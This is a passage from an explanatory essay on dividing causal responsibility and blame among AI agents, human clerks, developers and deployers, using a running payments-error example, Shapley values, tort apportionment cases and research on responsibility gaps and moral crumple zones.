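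They tested the definitions on a card game in which two agents play as a team against two opponents. They examined games that the agents had failed to win, including 50 in which the agents made 12 decisions per game. In at least half of those games, the but-for test included in a cause three or more decisions that the new definition would treat as background. Halpern and Pearl's definition included two or more. Correcting this changed the agents' combined degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. The results show that the choice of definition can change who looks responsible, but they don't prove that the new definition is right, since it set the standard for the comparison.

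Even in one five-round game that ended in a draw, Triantafyllou and colleagues found 19 distinct minimal sets of changes that would have produced a win. Their search tried every alternative, and they assumed that the investigator knew all the chance events and how each player made decisions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses a tree search to reduce the computation, but a real investigator would still have to find out how the players decide.

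### Effects that depend on another party's reaction

Suppose the agent had left a digit out of the account number instead of entering an old account number. The clerk would have noticed the short number at once, and the firm would have kept its money. The agent's actual entry therefore passes the but-for test when compared with this alternative. But leaving out a digit is hardly better work, and it would have prevented the loss only because the clerk would have noticed the mistake.

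*Agent-Specific Effects* provides a way to measure how much of an action's effect passes through another party. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI agent recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician can override it. When treatment fails, an investigator might ask what would have happened if the AI had recommended something else. A different recommendation could have helped because it was a better treatment, or because it would have led the clinician to override it.

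To separate the two, the investigator first works out how the clinician would have acted if the AI had made the other recommendation. The investigator then reruns the case with those actions but keeps the AI's original recommendations. Any improvement in the result must have come through the clinician.

The researchers looked at alternative decisions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even when the simulated clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), close to 40% of the AI's alternatives had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician. In those cases, an investigator who measured only the total effect could easily conclude that the AI had passed over a much better treatment. At full trust, the effect through the clinician fell to zero because the clinician never overrode the AI.

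The 2024 paper also separates out the part of an effect that comes from changes in the patient's condition. In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation to use a ventilator at step 10, and the treatment failed. If the clinician had instead given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 37 percentage points of that came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and about 45 came from changes in the patient's condition.

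The distinction is useful because a clinician can be expected to know what a drug does, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar version of an AI will respond to it. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician in this case might deserve 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it. The figures come from a simulator whose probabilities the researchers knew. A hospital would have to estimate, from far fewer cases, how its own doctors react.

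### Replaying an AI agent

Investigators can restart an AI agent just before the mistake, change one thing, and watch what happens, which they can't do with a person. But the results of such a replay are harder to interpret than they seem.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same agent can handle the same invoice differently each time. Suppose an investigator reruns the payments agent 20 times with nothing changed, and it uses the old account number in 6 runs and the correct one in the other 14. If the investigator then rewrote the agent's instructions, ran it once and got a correct payment, they would have learned almost nothing about the effect of the instructions, because the original instructions usually lead to a correct payment too.

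The remedy is to compare many changed runs with many unchanged ones. Suppose the investigator deletes the old account number from the invoice, and the agent makes no mistakes in 20 runs. The invoice's layout very likely contributed to the error, although 20 runs without a mistake are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

Even a large difference shows how the agent tends to behave, not what it would have done on that occasion with the same random numbers. Saving the random numbers from the original run helps to reproduce it exactly, but helps less once something has changed. The agent is then choosing between different words, and there is no single correct way to apply the old random numbers to the new choices. In their card game, Triantafyllou and colleagues had to pick one mathematical rule for doing this, and they warn that the choice of rule can significantly affect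 which decisions look like causes.

The agent and its surroundings may also have changed since the loss. A developer may have withdrawn the model, as happened to METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The supplier may have corrected its invoice. The log is also incomplete, because it records only what the agent looked up. To test what would have happened if the agent had looked up past payments, the investigator needs a copy of the payment history as it stood that morning. A firm that wants to replay its agent therefore has to save the databases the agent could have consulted, as well as the pages it read.

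People's decisions are even harder to replay. A clerk who knows that a payment led to a $100,000 loss will study it closely, even if they would not have done so on an ordinary afternoon. The firm can instead estimate the clerk's usual performance by planting errors in routine work and measuring how many the clerk catches. A fraudster's behavior may be impossible to predict, because a fraudster who saw one route blocked might have tried another.

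*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proposes that an investigator's uncertainty about how the parties behave should not increase anyone's blame. It calls this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. For example, if planted errors suggest that a careful check by this clerk catches between 80% and 95% of errors, the investigator should assume 80% when judging the skipped check. As a result, some of the loss may be attributed to nobody.

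### An omission needs a baseline

The clerk contributed to the loss by not checking the payment. This raises a problem, because the receptionist and the finance director didn't check it either, and a careful check by any of them would probably have prevented the loss.

Halpern illustrates the same problem with a hospital of 100 doctors. The doctor assigned to Billy forgets to treat him, and he stays ill. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so all 100 omissions pass the but-for test. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock solve this by considering only alternatives that are at least as normal as what happened. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them, not other doctors' patients, so only the omission by Billy's own doctor counts as a cause. For the same reason, the clerk's skipped check is a cause of the lost payment and the receptionist's isn't.

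An omission is therefore a cause only relative to some standard of expected conduct, and people can disagree about the standard. "Normal" may mean what people usually do, what they ought to do, or what they have agreed to do. If clerks at the firm check only one payment in ten, skipping a check is normal in the first sense but may still break the terms of the job. Under that first sense, carelessness would count as a cause less often as it became more common. The job's requirements are a better standard, unless the firm made them impossible to meet by allowing only three seconds to check each payment.

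Halpern admits that this freedom is a weakness, because someone who can choose what counts as normal can make any claim of causation false. The firm can limit the temptation to do this by writing down what it expects of each party before anything goes wrong.

The next table shows how much the choice matters. Each row changes one party's conduct and keeps the other facts of the wrong payment the same.

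| Party | Baseline | Chance that the loss still happens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Enters the right account | 0% |
| Clerk | Checks this payment carefully | 10% |
| Clerk | Carefully checks half of all payments, chosen at random | 55% |
| Clerk | Studies a screen that doesn't show the account number | 100% |
| Developer | Supplies an agent with a 1% error rate | 0% to 50% |
| Developer | Supplies the same agent, with the 2% error rate that the contract allows | 100% |

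The range for the better agent reflects the same uncertainty about luck as the range for the clerk's glance. If the better agent's mistakes are half of the old agent's, there is a 50% chance that it would have made this one. If it makes mistakes only on payments that the old agent got right, it would certainly have avoided this one.

### Comparing the team with a person working alone

When a firm has recently introduced AI, an obvious baseline is how people did the work before. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) use this baseline to classify errors as avoidable if a human working alone would not have made them, and inevitable otherwise. They also record whether the AI flagged the case for human review.

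They tested this on a set of 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A simple AI model decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a "doctor", played by a stronger AI model. The combined system made 158 errors. The doctor would have avoided 73 of them by working alone. The other 85 would have happened anyway, and the AI had flagged only two of those.

Qi and colleagues hold the AI and the designer of its flagging rule responsible for the 73 avoidable errors, which makes sense because passing those cases on would have prevented the mistakes. But they also hold both responsible for the 83 inevitable errors that the AI didn't flag. They accept that this may seem counterintuitive, since a flag would have changed nothing, but argue that a responsible AI should always consider asking for help. That may be a sensible duty to impose, but it is a different kind of responsibility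 from having caused the error.

Sorting only the team's errors also leaves out the cases in which the AI was right and the doctor would have been wrong. The overall scores include those cases as well as the errors. On F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, the doctor alone scored 0.896 and the combined system scored 0.831, so adding the AI did more harm than good here. The doctor was another AI model, so the result is weak evidence about hospitals.

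In a second test, GPT-4 replaced one of two people grading school essays. The new grades had an agreement score of 0.478 with the official ones, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Qi and colleagues took the difference, 0.522, as the degree of blameworthiness. But the official grades came from human graders, and any disagreement with them counts against the new system, even when GPT-4 gave the fairer grade.

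### What the other parties are doing

The investigator also has to decide what to assume about everyone else. The simplest choice is to change one party's conduct and leave the others as they were. This answers the but-for question, but the amounts for each party don't sum to the actual loss. In the wrong payment case, correcting the agent prevents the whole loss and correcting the clerk prevents 90% of it, for a total of 190%. In the forged account case, correcting either agent alone prevents nothing, so the total is zero. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same two faults when they measured how much each agent could have improved a team's result on its own. This method can assign more blame than the team's total inefficiency, and it assigns very little when agents needed to change together to improve the result.

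The alternative is to assume that the others were doing their best. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution* illustrates this with two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they will certainly crash. If only the first brakes, the chance of a crash is 20%, because it may skid. If only the second brakes, the chance is 60%, and if both brake, it is 12%. The first car's failure to brake therefore raises the chance of a crash by 80 percentage points if the second car doesn't brake, but by only 48 points if the second car does.

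The effect of the agent's error in the payments case varies even more. The error raises the chance of a loss from 0% to 100% when the clerk doesn't check, but only to 10% when the clerk checks carefully. Both figures are correct answers to a counterfactual question, so anyone who wants to give the agent a single share of the loss needs a rule for combining them.

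## Dividing the outcome into shares with the Shapley value

The agent's error has an effect of 10 percentage points when the clerk checks carefully and 100 points when the clerk doesn't check. The Shapley value averages the two, which gives the agent a share of 55%. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, and researchers have since used it to divide costs, damages and blame.

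### Averaging over every order

The calculation starts with a number v(S) for every group S of the parties. In the payments example, v(S) is the chance of the loss when the parties in S act as they did and the rest act properly. If only the agent errs, a careful clerk misses the error one time in ten, so v(agent) = 0.1. If only the clerk fails, there is no error to miss, so v(clerk) = 0. If both fail, the money certainly goes to the wrong account, so v(both) = 1.

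Suppose both parties start out acting properly and switch to their actual conduct one at a time. Each party's added effect is how much the chance of a loss rises when that party switches.

| Order of switching | Agent adds | Clerk adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, then clerk | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Clerk, then agent | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The agent's causal share of the $100,000 is therefore $55,000, and the clerk's is $45,000. For n parties, the share of party i is:

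φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out party i, and |S| is the number of parties in S. The last bracket is what party i adds when it joins S. The fraction is the proportion of the n! possible orderings of the parties in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The shares can be derived more quickly by dividing the loss into two parts. The agent's error alone accounts for 0.1 of the loss, and the other 0.9 needed both failures. The Shapley value gives the agent the 0.1 and splits the 0.9 equally, because nothing in v(S) favours either party. The equal split therefore doesn't uncover the separate contributions that Alchian and Demsetz thought joint work lacked.

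### Four axioms

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms.

*Efficiency* means the shares add up to the whole loss. Correcting one party at a time assigned 190% of the wrong payment and none of the forged one, but the Shapley value assigns 100% of each.

*Symmetry* means that two parties get equal shares if they add the same amount to every group. When two agents confirm the forged account and one confirmation is enough, each gets half.

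Under the *null player* axiom, a party that adds nothing to any group gets a share of zero. A developer who supplied an agent with the 2% error rate that the contract allowed gets zero, because the developer's actual conduct was the same as its proper conduct.

*Additivity* means that each party's share of a combined loss equals the sum of its shares of the separate losses. It shouldn't matter whether the firm treats the $100,000 loss and a $2,000 late fee as one loss or two.

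None of these axioms takes account of how the loss came about. Suppose again that the second agent confirmed the forged account after the first had released the money. Either confirmation would have been enough, so v(S) is 1 for either agent alone and for both together. The Shapley value therefore assigns half the loss to the second agent, which did nothing to cause it. Before dividing the loss, an investigator has to test whether each party's conduct was a cause of it, and leave out any party whose conduct was not.

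### Different shares for the same conduct

The clerk skipped one check. How much of the loss that comes to depends on what the investigator assumes about everything else.

| Assumption | Agent | Deployer | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proper check catches 90% of errors | 0.55 | – | 0.45 |
| A proper check catches 50% of errors | 0.75 | – | 0.25 |
| The deployer should also have set a payment limit | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
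| The agent is two sub-agents that both had to err | 0.35 + 0.35 | – | 0.30 |

If a typical clerk catches only half of all errors, v(agent) rises to 0.5, and only the other half of the loss depended on both failures. The clerk's share falls to 0.25 because skipping a weak check adds less to the expected loss.

The third row assumes that a payment limit would have held the $100,000 until somebody phoned the supplier and discovered the mistake. The loss then required both the agent's error and the missing limit. Even with a careful clerk, those two failures would have caused the loss one time in ten, so the agent and the deployer split 0.1. All three parties split the other 0.9.

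In the last row, one sub-agent reads the account number and another compares it with the supplier's file. The arithmetic is the same as for the deployer, but here only the description has changed, not the software or the clerk. With nine sub-agents that all had to err, the clerk's share would be 0.09.

The number of parties counted can also favour the developer. Suppose the firm employs a second clerk, whose careful check would catch 90% of whatever the first clerk missed, and both clerks skip their checks. The agent's share falls from 0.55 to 0.37, although the agent is no better than before.

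A sensible rule is to count everything one party controls as one party. The sub-agents belong to a single developer, so they count once. The deployer made its own decision about the payment limit, so it counts separately. The firm should settle the list before a loss, when nobody knows who will benefit from splitting or merging the parties.

### Risk that belongs to nobody

Some risk remains even when everyone acts properly. Chunyan Mu and Muhammad Najib apply the Shapley value to the two self-driving cars at the snowy junction in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. Neither car brakes, and they crash. The first car's failure to brake raises the chance of a crash by 0.48 or 0.80, depending on whether the second car brakes, so its share is the average, 0.64. The second car's failure raises it by 0.08 or 0.40, depending on whether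 the first car brakes, so its share is 0.24.

The shares add up to 0.88. The missing 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, and Mu and Najib assign it to nobody. Their version of the efficiency axiom covers only the risk that the parties could have avoided.

The first car bears the larger share because its brakes would have worked 80% of the time, compared with 40% for the second car's, so failing to use them gave up more protection. If the second car had perfect brakes, its share would rise to 0.60 and the first car's would fall to 0.40, even though neither car's behavior changed.

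That seems reasonable for a car that could easily have prevented the crash, but it also means an owner who lets the brakes wear out reduces the car's share. An investigator can avoid this by counting good maintenance as part of proper conduct. The same goes for a clerk who catches few errors because the firm didn't train them.

Mu and Najib assume that everyone outside the group does whatever makes the bad outcome least likely, so the standard of proper conduct changes with the outcome. As a result, a party's shares for two separate outcomes can fail to add up to its share for "one or the other". Mu and Najib state that the shares do add up if the outcomes can't happen together and the parties could have acted in a way that left some chance of neither happening, but this condition isn't strong enough. Suppose a driver takes a road that always ends in a crash, and the only other road ends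 in a breakdown 90% of the time. The driver's share is 1 for the crash and 0 for the breakdown, but only 0.1 for "a crash or a breakdown", because the other road would have avoided both only 10% of the time. The problem disappears if the investigator fixes the proper conduct in advance and uses it for every outcome.

### When only the group could have prevented the outcome

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the Shapley value to divide the blame of a group whose members could have coordinated. In its example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all overfish. No fisherman could have saved the fish alone, and judging each one's choice separately gives each almost no blame.

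Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the blame of the group as a whole. For each feasible plan, they take the amount by which coordination would have lowered the chance of the bad outcome and multiply it by (N − extra cost)/N, where N controls how heavily cost counts. The group's blame is the highest result. If the fishermen share no common language, the cost of coordinating may be close to N, which makes the group's blame close to zero. If a system of fines would have lowered the risk by 0.9 at a cost of one-fifth of N, the group's blame is 0.72. The fishermen are all in the same position, so each gets an equal share, which is 0.0072.

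They justify this division with a theorem by the economist Peyton Young, who replaced Shapley's null player and additivity axioms with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that if a party adds at least as much to every group in one case as in another, its share in the first case must be at least as large. Again, only the Shapley value satisfies this axiom together with efficiency and symmetry.

In their second example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. One member votes no and believes that each of the others has a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believes each member who joins a persuasion campaign, at a cost of 100, would raise those chances by 5 percentage points. Changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. The table shows how the blame for the bill's failure changes when one of these facts changes.

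| Change | Blame of the whole committee | Blame of the member |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Each campaigner adds 3 points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| The others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

When campaigning is less effective, the committee's blame falls but the member's rises slightly, because her vote matters more when the group has few good options. She still gets some blame if she votes yes, because she could also have campaigned. People may disagree about whether a member who voted the right way deserves blame for not lobbying the others, but the method makes that judgement explicit.

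Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge the philosopher David Cooper's objection that some collective responsibility can't be divided. Cooper compared it to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient supplies a definite part of it. Someone who agrees with Cooper can stop before the last step and report that 0.1 of the lost payment came from the agent alone and 0.9 from the agent and the clerk together.

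### Rival rules

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the Shapley value with four other rules in their 2021 paper on blame. They start from the actual result and measure how much each group could have improved it if everyone else had still acted as they did. In the payments example, this method gives the same Shapley shares as starting from proper conduct.

Their simplest rule, *marginal contribution*, blames each party for the loss it could have prevented alone. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have prevented. The *Banzhaf index*, like the Shapley value, averages a party's added effect, but it gives equal weight to every group rather than to every order. *Average participation*, which Triantafyllou and colleagues devised, splits the loss each group could have prevented equally among the members who can make a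 difference, then averages the results over all groups. The table applies the five rules to the payments firm.

| Rule | Wrong payment: agent, clerk | Forged account: each agent | Wrong payment and no limit: agent, deployer, clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1.00, 0.90 | 0 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.90 |
| Max-efficient rationality | Many splits, total 1 | 0 | Many splits, total 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 |
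| Banzhaf index | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.275, 0.275, 0.225 |
| Average participation | 0.50, 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.32 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated team of four agents that repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower route. All four always take the upper route, but the team succeeds only if enough of them take the lower. If one agent is enough, any of them could have prevented the failure alone, and marginal contribution assigns the agents a total of four times the actual loss. If the team needs two, no agent could have prevented the failure alone, and both marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assign nothing.

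The Banzhaf index, by contrast, assigns too much of the loss when the team needs two agents. Each agent makes the difference for three of the eight possible groups of its teammates, so the four shares add up to 150% of the loss. Average participation never assigns too much, but its total falls from 100% of the loss to 73%, 33% and 7% as the number of agents needed rises from one to four. The Shapley value always assigns 100%, which makes it the best of the five for explaining a whole loss, although it can give a party more blame for making the better choice.

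### Apportioning damages

Judges divide losses too, usually without naming a formula. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argued that some court decisions follow the logic of the Shapley value. Their main example is *Webb v Barclays Bank*, an English case from 2001. Mrs Webb worked at the bank and had a leg weakened by childhood polio. She tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt, and hospital doctors then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her claim for £165,953 and asked the hospital trust to contribute.

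The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 to the fall alone and £112,008 to the amputation. Mrs Webb was in the doctors' care because of the bank's negligence, so the court held the bank 25% responsible for the amputation and the trust 75%. The bank was therefore liable for £81,947 and the trust for £84,006.

This is a *weighted* Shapley value. Each party bears the harm it would have caused alone, and the two split the harm that required both in proportion to their weights. Equal weights would have left the bank with £109,949 and the trust with £56,004. Ferey and Dehez find the same two steps in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, under which courts should divide damages first by causation, then by responsibility.

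They call a division "unobjectionable" if no group pays less than the harm it would have caused alone, or more than the harm its conduct added. In the payments example, this allows the agent any share from 0.1 to 1 and the clerk any share up to 0.9. The causal facts don't narrow these ranges further. Splitting the jointly caused harm evenly is the natural choice if the parties were equally at fault, but arbitrary otherwise.

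Ferey and Dehez also compared the Shapley value with other rules for injuries that happen in sequence. Suppose three injurers in turn add £60,000, £12,000 and £30,000 of harm, and none of the later harm would have happened without the earlier injuries. The Shapley value assigns the £60,000 to the first injurer, splits the £12,000 equally between the first two, and splits the £30,000 equally among all three, so they pay £76,000, £16,000 and £10,000. An equal division would charge each injurer £34,000, more than the last one added and much less than the first would have caused alone.

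Of two more sophisticated rules, one charges the last injurer £14,000 and the other £6,000. Both amounts depend on the £12,000 of harm that happened before that injurer was involved. Ferey and Dehez think the last injurer's share shouldn't depend on earlier harm, and of the four rules, only the Shapley value meets this condition.

Sometimes every division is open to objection. If two fires meet and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed, each fire-setter would have to pay for the entire house. The Shapley value still assigns half to each. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, extend the method to other harms that had more causes than were necessary to produce them.

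### The baseline does the moral work

Critics can fairly object that somebody makes the important judgement before applying the formula, by deciding what counts as proper conduct. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) discusses a cricket ground whose wall should be ten feet high but is only nine. A ball clears it at more than ten feet and hurts somebody. The owner's negligence made no difference compared with building a proper wall, but the injury would not have happened if the owner had not run a cricket ground at all.

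In their pollution example, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units, but firm A emits 15 and firm B emits 25. The harm is the square of total emissions, or 1,600. If proper conduct means keeping to the limit, the Shapley value gives A 300 and B 900, and the remaining 400 is harm that the rules permitted. If it means emitting nothing (the no-activity baseline), A gets 600 and B gets 1,000, so A's share doubles although its emissions are the same. Lando and Schweizer report near agreement among scholars that courts compare negligence with due care, but a court may have to use the no-activity baseline when nobody can tell how much harm careful conduct would have caused.

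The baseline must also include whatever else was about to happen. Ferey and Dehez discuss a New Hampshire case in which a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric wire that a company had negligently left exposed, and died. If the wire had been safe, he would have fallen onto the rocks below. The court limited the company's liability to the value of his prospects as he fell.

All the rival rules need a baseline too, so this isn't a reason to prefer one of them. Where people disagree about the standard, a range is better than a single figure, which would hide the disagreement. The clerk's share, for example, is 0.45 if a proper check catches 90% of errors and 0.25 if it catches half.

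### Do bigger contributors get more blame?

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that under the Shapley value, blame tends to fall on whoever contributes more to a task, which may not match people's sense of responsibility in joint work. They would instead judge an AI by the standard it ought to meet.

The objection that the Shapley value penalizes parties for doing more work is strong if the baseline is the party's absence. An agent that prepares every payment then counts as a cause of every wrong one, while someone who did no work looks innocent. The objection is much weaker if the baseline is proper conduct, because good work then adds nothing to a party's share. Volume still affects a party's total across many losses. An agent that prepares 900 payments will make about nine times as many errors as a temp who prepares 100 with equal care, so a fair comparison has to use errors per payment.

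A share can also be negative. Lando and Schweizer imagine a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug and a nurse who forgets to give it. The nurse's mistake saves the patient's life but leaves the disease untreated. Suppose the resulting setback costs 100 and the wrong drug would have caused a loss of 1,000. The doctor's share is then 500 and the nurse's is −400, so the nurse would earn a reward for forgetting. Lando and Schweizer consider it an advantage that the Shapley value counts the harm a mistake prevents. That is reasonable when measuring effects, but few hospitals would want to reward a nurse for forgetting to give a drug.

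Another argument for the Shapley value is that it can encourage people to take care. Under the but-for test, two careless agents that each confirm a forged account can both escape liability, so the people behind them may have no reason to improve either one. Lando and Schweizer show that if the parties act at the same time and the careless ones pay their Shapley shares, everyone has the right incentive to take care. This doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, because the court in their model can see who was careless, while Holmström's principal can't.

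### Many parties and uncertain figures

The number of groups doubles with each new party. Two parties form four groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024. For the 1,200 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, the number of groups has 362 digits. Mu and Najib's algorithm needs only modest memory, but it still has to go through the groups one by one.

An investigator can reduce the work by drawing orders at random and averaging a party's added effect over them. If nobody's failure makes the loss less likely, 1,000 random orders will usually give a share within about three percentage points of the exact one. Interchangeable parties, such as the fishermen, also reduce the work because only their number matters. Ferey and Dehez need only one figure per injurer when injuries follow one another, as in *Webb*.

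Getting accurate figures is often harder than calculating the shares from them. Ferey and Dehez point to asbestos cases, in which several firms exposed the same worker over many years. Nobody observed what would have happened with only some of the exposures, so a court would have to rely on statistical models of the disease.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested ways of assigning blame when an investigator doesn't know exactly how the parties behave. Using the best single estimate of their behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Assuming the most favourable plausible behaviour for the team as a whole never assigned too much blame in total, but it could still give an individual agent too much. Only their Blackstone correction, which takes the lowest plausible share for each agent separately, avoided blaming any agent too much.

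If a careful check catches between 80% and 95% of errors, the clerk's share is between 0.40 and 0.475, and the agent's is between 0.525 and 0.60. The lower figure for each assigns $40,000 to the clerk and $52,500 to the agent. The evidence is too imprecise to divide the remaining $7,500 between them. Testing with more planted errors would narrow the range and reduce the unassigned amount.

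## Judging blame: knowledge, control and the pull towards the nearest human

The clerk's causal share of the lost $100,000 is $45,000 if a proper check catches 90% of errors. That figure depends on how much the skipped check raised the chance of a loss, not on why the clerk skipped it. If a manager had announced that morning that the agent no longer needed checking, the clerk's share measured against a careful check would still be $45,000, but few people would blame the clerk for following the instruction.

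Luck also makes blame differ from causal share. The agent gets 98% of payments right, so 49 out of 50 skipped checks do no damage. The clerk is just as careless each time, but has a share in causing a loss only when the payment is wrong.

### Ten payments a day or a thousand

An investigator judging whether the clerk is to blame has to ask whether the clerk could foresee the harm, could have acted otherwise, and had the job of preventing it. The answers depend heavily on the workload. If a careful check takes two minutes, the clerk can do at most 240 in an eight-hour day, and cannot check everything carefully if given more.

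| Question | Ten payments a day | A thousand payments a day |
|---|---|---|
| Could the clerk foresee a loss? | Yes, though a wrong payment arrives only about once a week | Yes, about 20 wrong payments arrive every day |
| Could the clerk have prevented this one? | Very probably, since checking everything takes 20 minutes | Only if it was one of the 240 payments there was time to check |
| Was it the clerk's job? | Yes | On paper, but the full job would take 33 hours a day |

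Foresight counts more heavily against the busy clerk, who can be certain that some wrong payments are going out. But knowing this doesn't help anyone identify them. A clerk who checks 240 payments at random will catch about four of the day's 20 errors.

If proper conduct means checking 240 payments at random, the clerk would have had a 24% chance of reaching this one and a 21.6% chance of preventing the loss. A busy clerk who checked nothing then has a Shapley share of $10,800 instead of $45,000. A clerk who checked 240 but didn't reach this one has a share of zero.

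The clerk doesn't have to choose at random, though. A payment of $100,000 is probably among the largest of the day, and a sensible clerk would start with those. In that case the share goes back up to $45,000, and the workload is a poor excuse for missing this payment, though it would be a good one for missing a payment of $300.

A clerk who can't check every payment can still tell the manager. The manager is then a better candidate for blame, because they know that three-quarters of the payments go out unchecked and have both the power and the duty to hire another clerk or set a payment limit. A clerk who knew about the problem for months and kept quiet is harder to excuse, unless speaking up would have put their job at risk.

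### Losses with nobody to blame

The remaining $55,000 is the agent's share. The agent isn't a suitable target for blame, and the developer supplied an agent with the 2% error rate that the contract allowed. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of situation a "responsibility gap". He argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns can't fully predict or control what it will do, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for it.

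Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, apply this worry to AI agents. They point out that no single person controls every link in the chain, that agents act faster than people can intervene, and that existing rules assume a sequence of human decisions. They also warn that engineers use "autonomous" for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can choose its own moral principles. An investigator who explains a failure by saying the agent acted autonomously has probably stopped too early. In the payments case, people gave the agent permission to send $100,000 and decided against a limit.

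Others deny that AI creates a new gap. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the problem is either the older one of many hands, where many people each contribute a little, or the question of whether a group itself can be responsible. Gong (2025) proposes that when nobody seems responsible, responsibility falls mainly on people who voluntarily made the choice that left the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally. A manager who earned a cost-cutting bonus by giving one clerk 1,000 payments a day to handle fits this description, but the clerk doesn't. Gong holds that, in theory, every gap contains at least one such person. This is doubtful, because a hospital administrator who introduces an AI system to shorten waiting lists may expect no personal benefit.

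Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than none. By "responsible" he means answerable, so that others can fairly demand an explanation. On his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with the driver. If a self-driving lorry hits someone, its engineers, testers, interface designers and user may all owe a similar explanation.

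Kiener agrees with the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that responsibility is "not to be cut up, like a pie". If they're right, Shapley shares can divide a $100,000 loss but not the duty to explain it. A bigger contribution may strengthen that duty, but philosophers disagree about what makes a contribution bigger. Suppose two people confirm a forged account. If causing something means making a difference to it, each contributes more when the firm requires both confirmations before paying, because either could have stopped the payment. On a rival theory, causing something means transferring energy to it, and each contributes more when one confirmation is enough, because each supplies everything the payment needs.

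When dozens of people are responsible for an outcome, it isn't practical to hold them all to account, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. He suggests that someone can avoid this problem by volunteering to answer for the outcome.

Kiener's argument doesn't fully close Matthias's gap, because a person can owe an explanation without being to blame. He anticipates this objection and replies that his critics must show why blame is still needed once people have answered for the outcome. His reply seems right for losses nobody could reasonably have prevented, such as those from errors that even a careful clerk misses. It is less convincing for a developer that knew about a defect and shipped the agent anyway, though Kiener accepts that blame may be appropriate when an inquiry uncovers fault.

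### The moral crumple zone

People often single out one person to blame, usually whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

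One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off pumps that had started automatically. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident.

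Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to accounts that blame only them and leave out the people who designed the control room and cut corners on maintenance.

Some office workers are in a similar position even when nothing has gone wrong. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes interviews by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee with 16 US workers who use AI in healthcare, finance and management. In some of these jobs, the AI decides whether to grant a loan, and the worker has to explain the decision to the customer. Some workers could neither change the decision nor fully explain it. The researchers chose contrasting cases, so the interviews don't show how common this is.

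SmarterArticles also points out a tension in recent management advice, which tells firms both to name one accountable human for every decision and to treat responsibility as shared. Naming someone is much easier than sharing responsibility, and the person named could easily be someone like the clerk.

### Measuring how much the human decided

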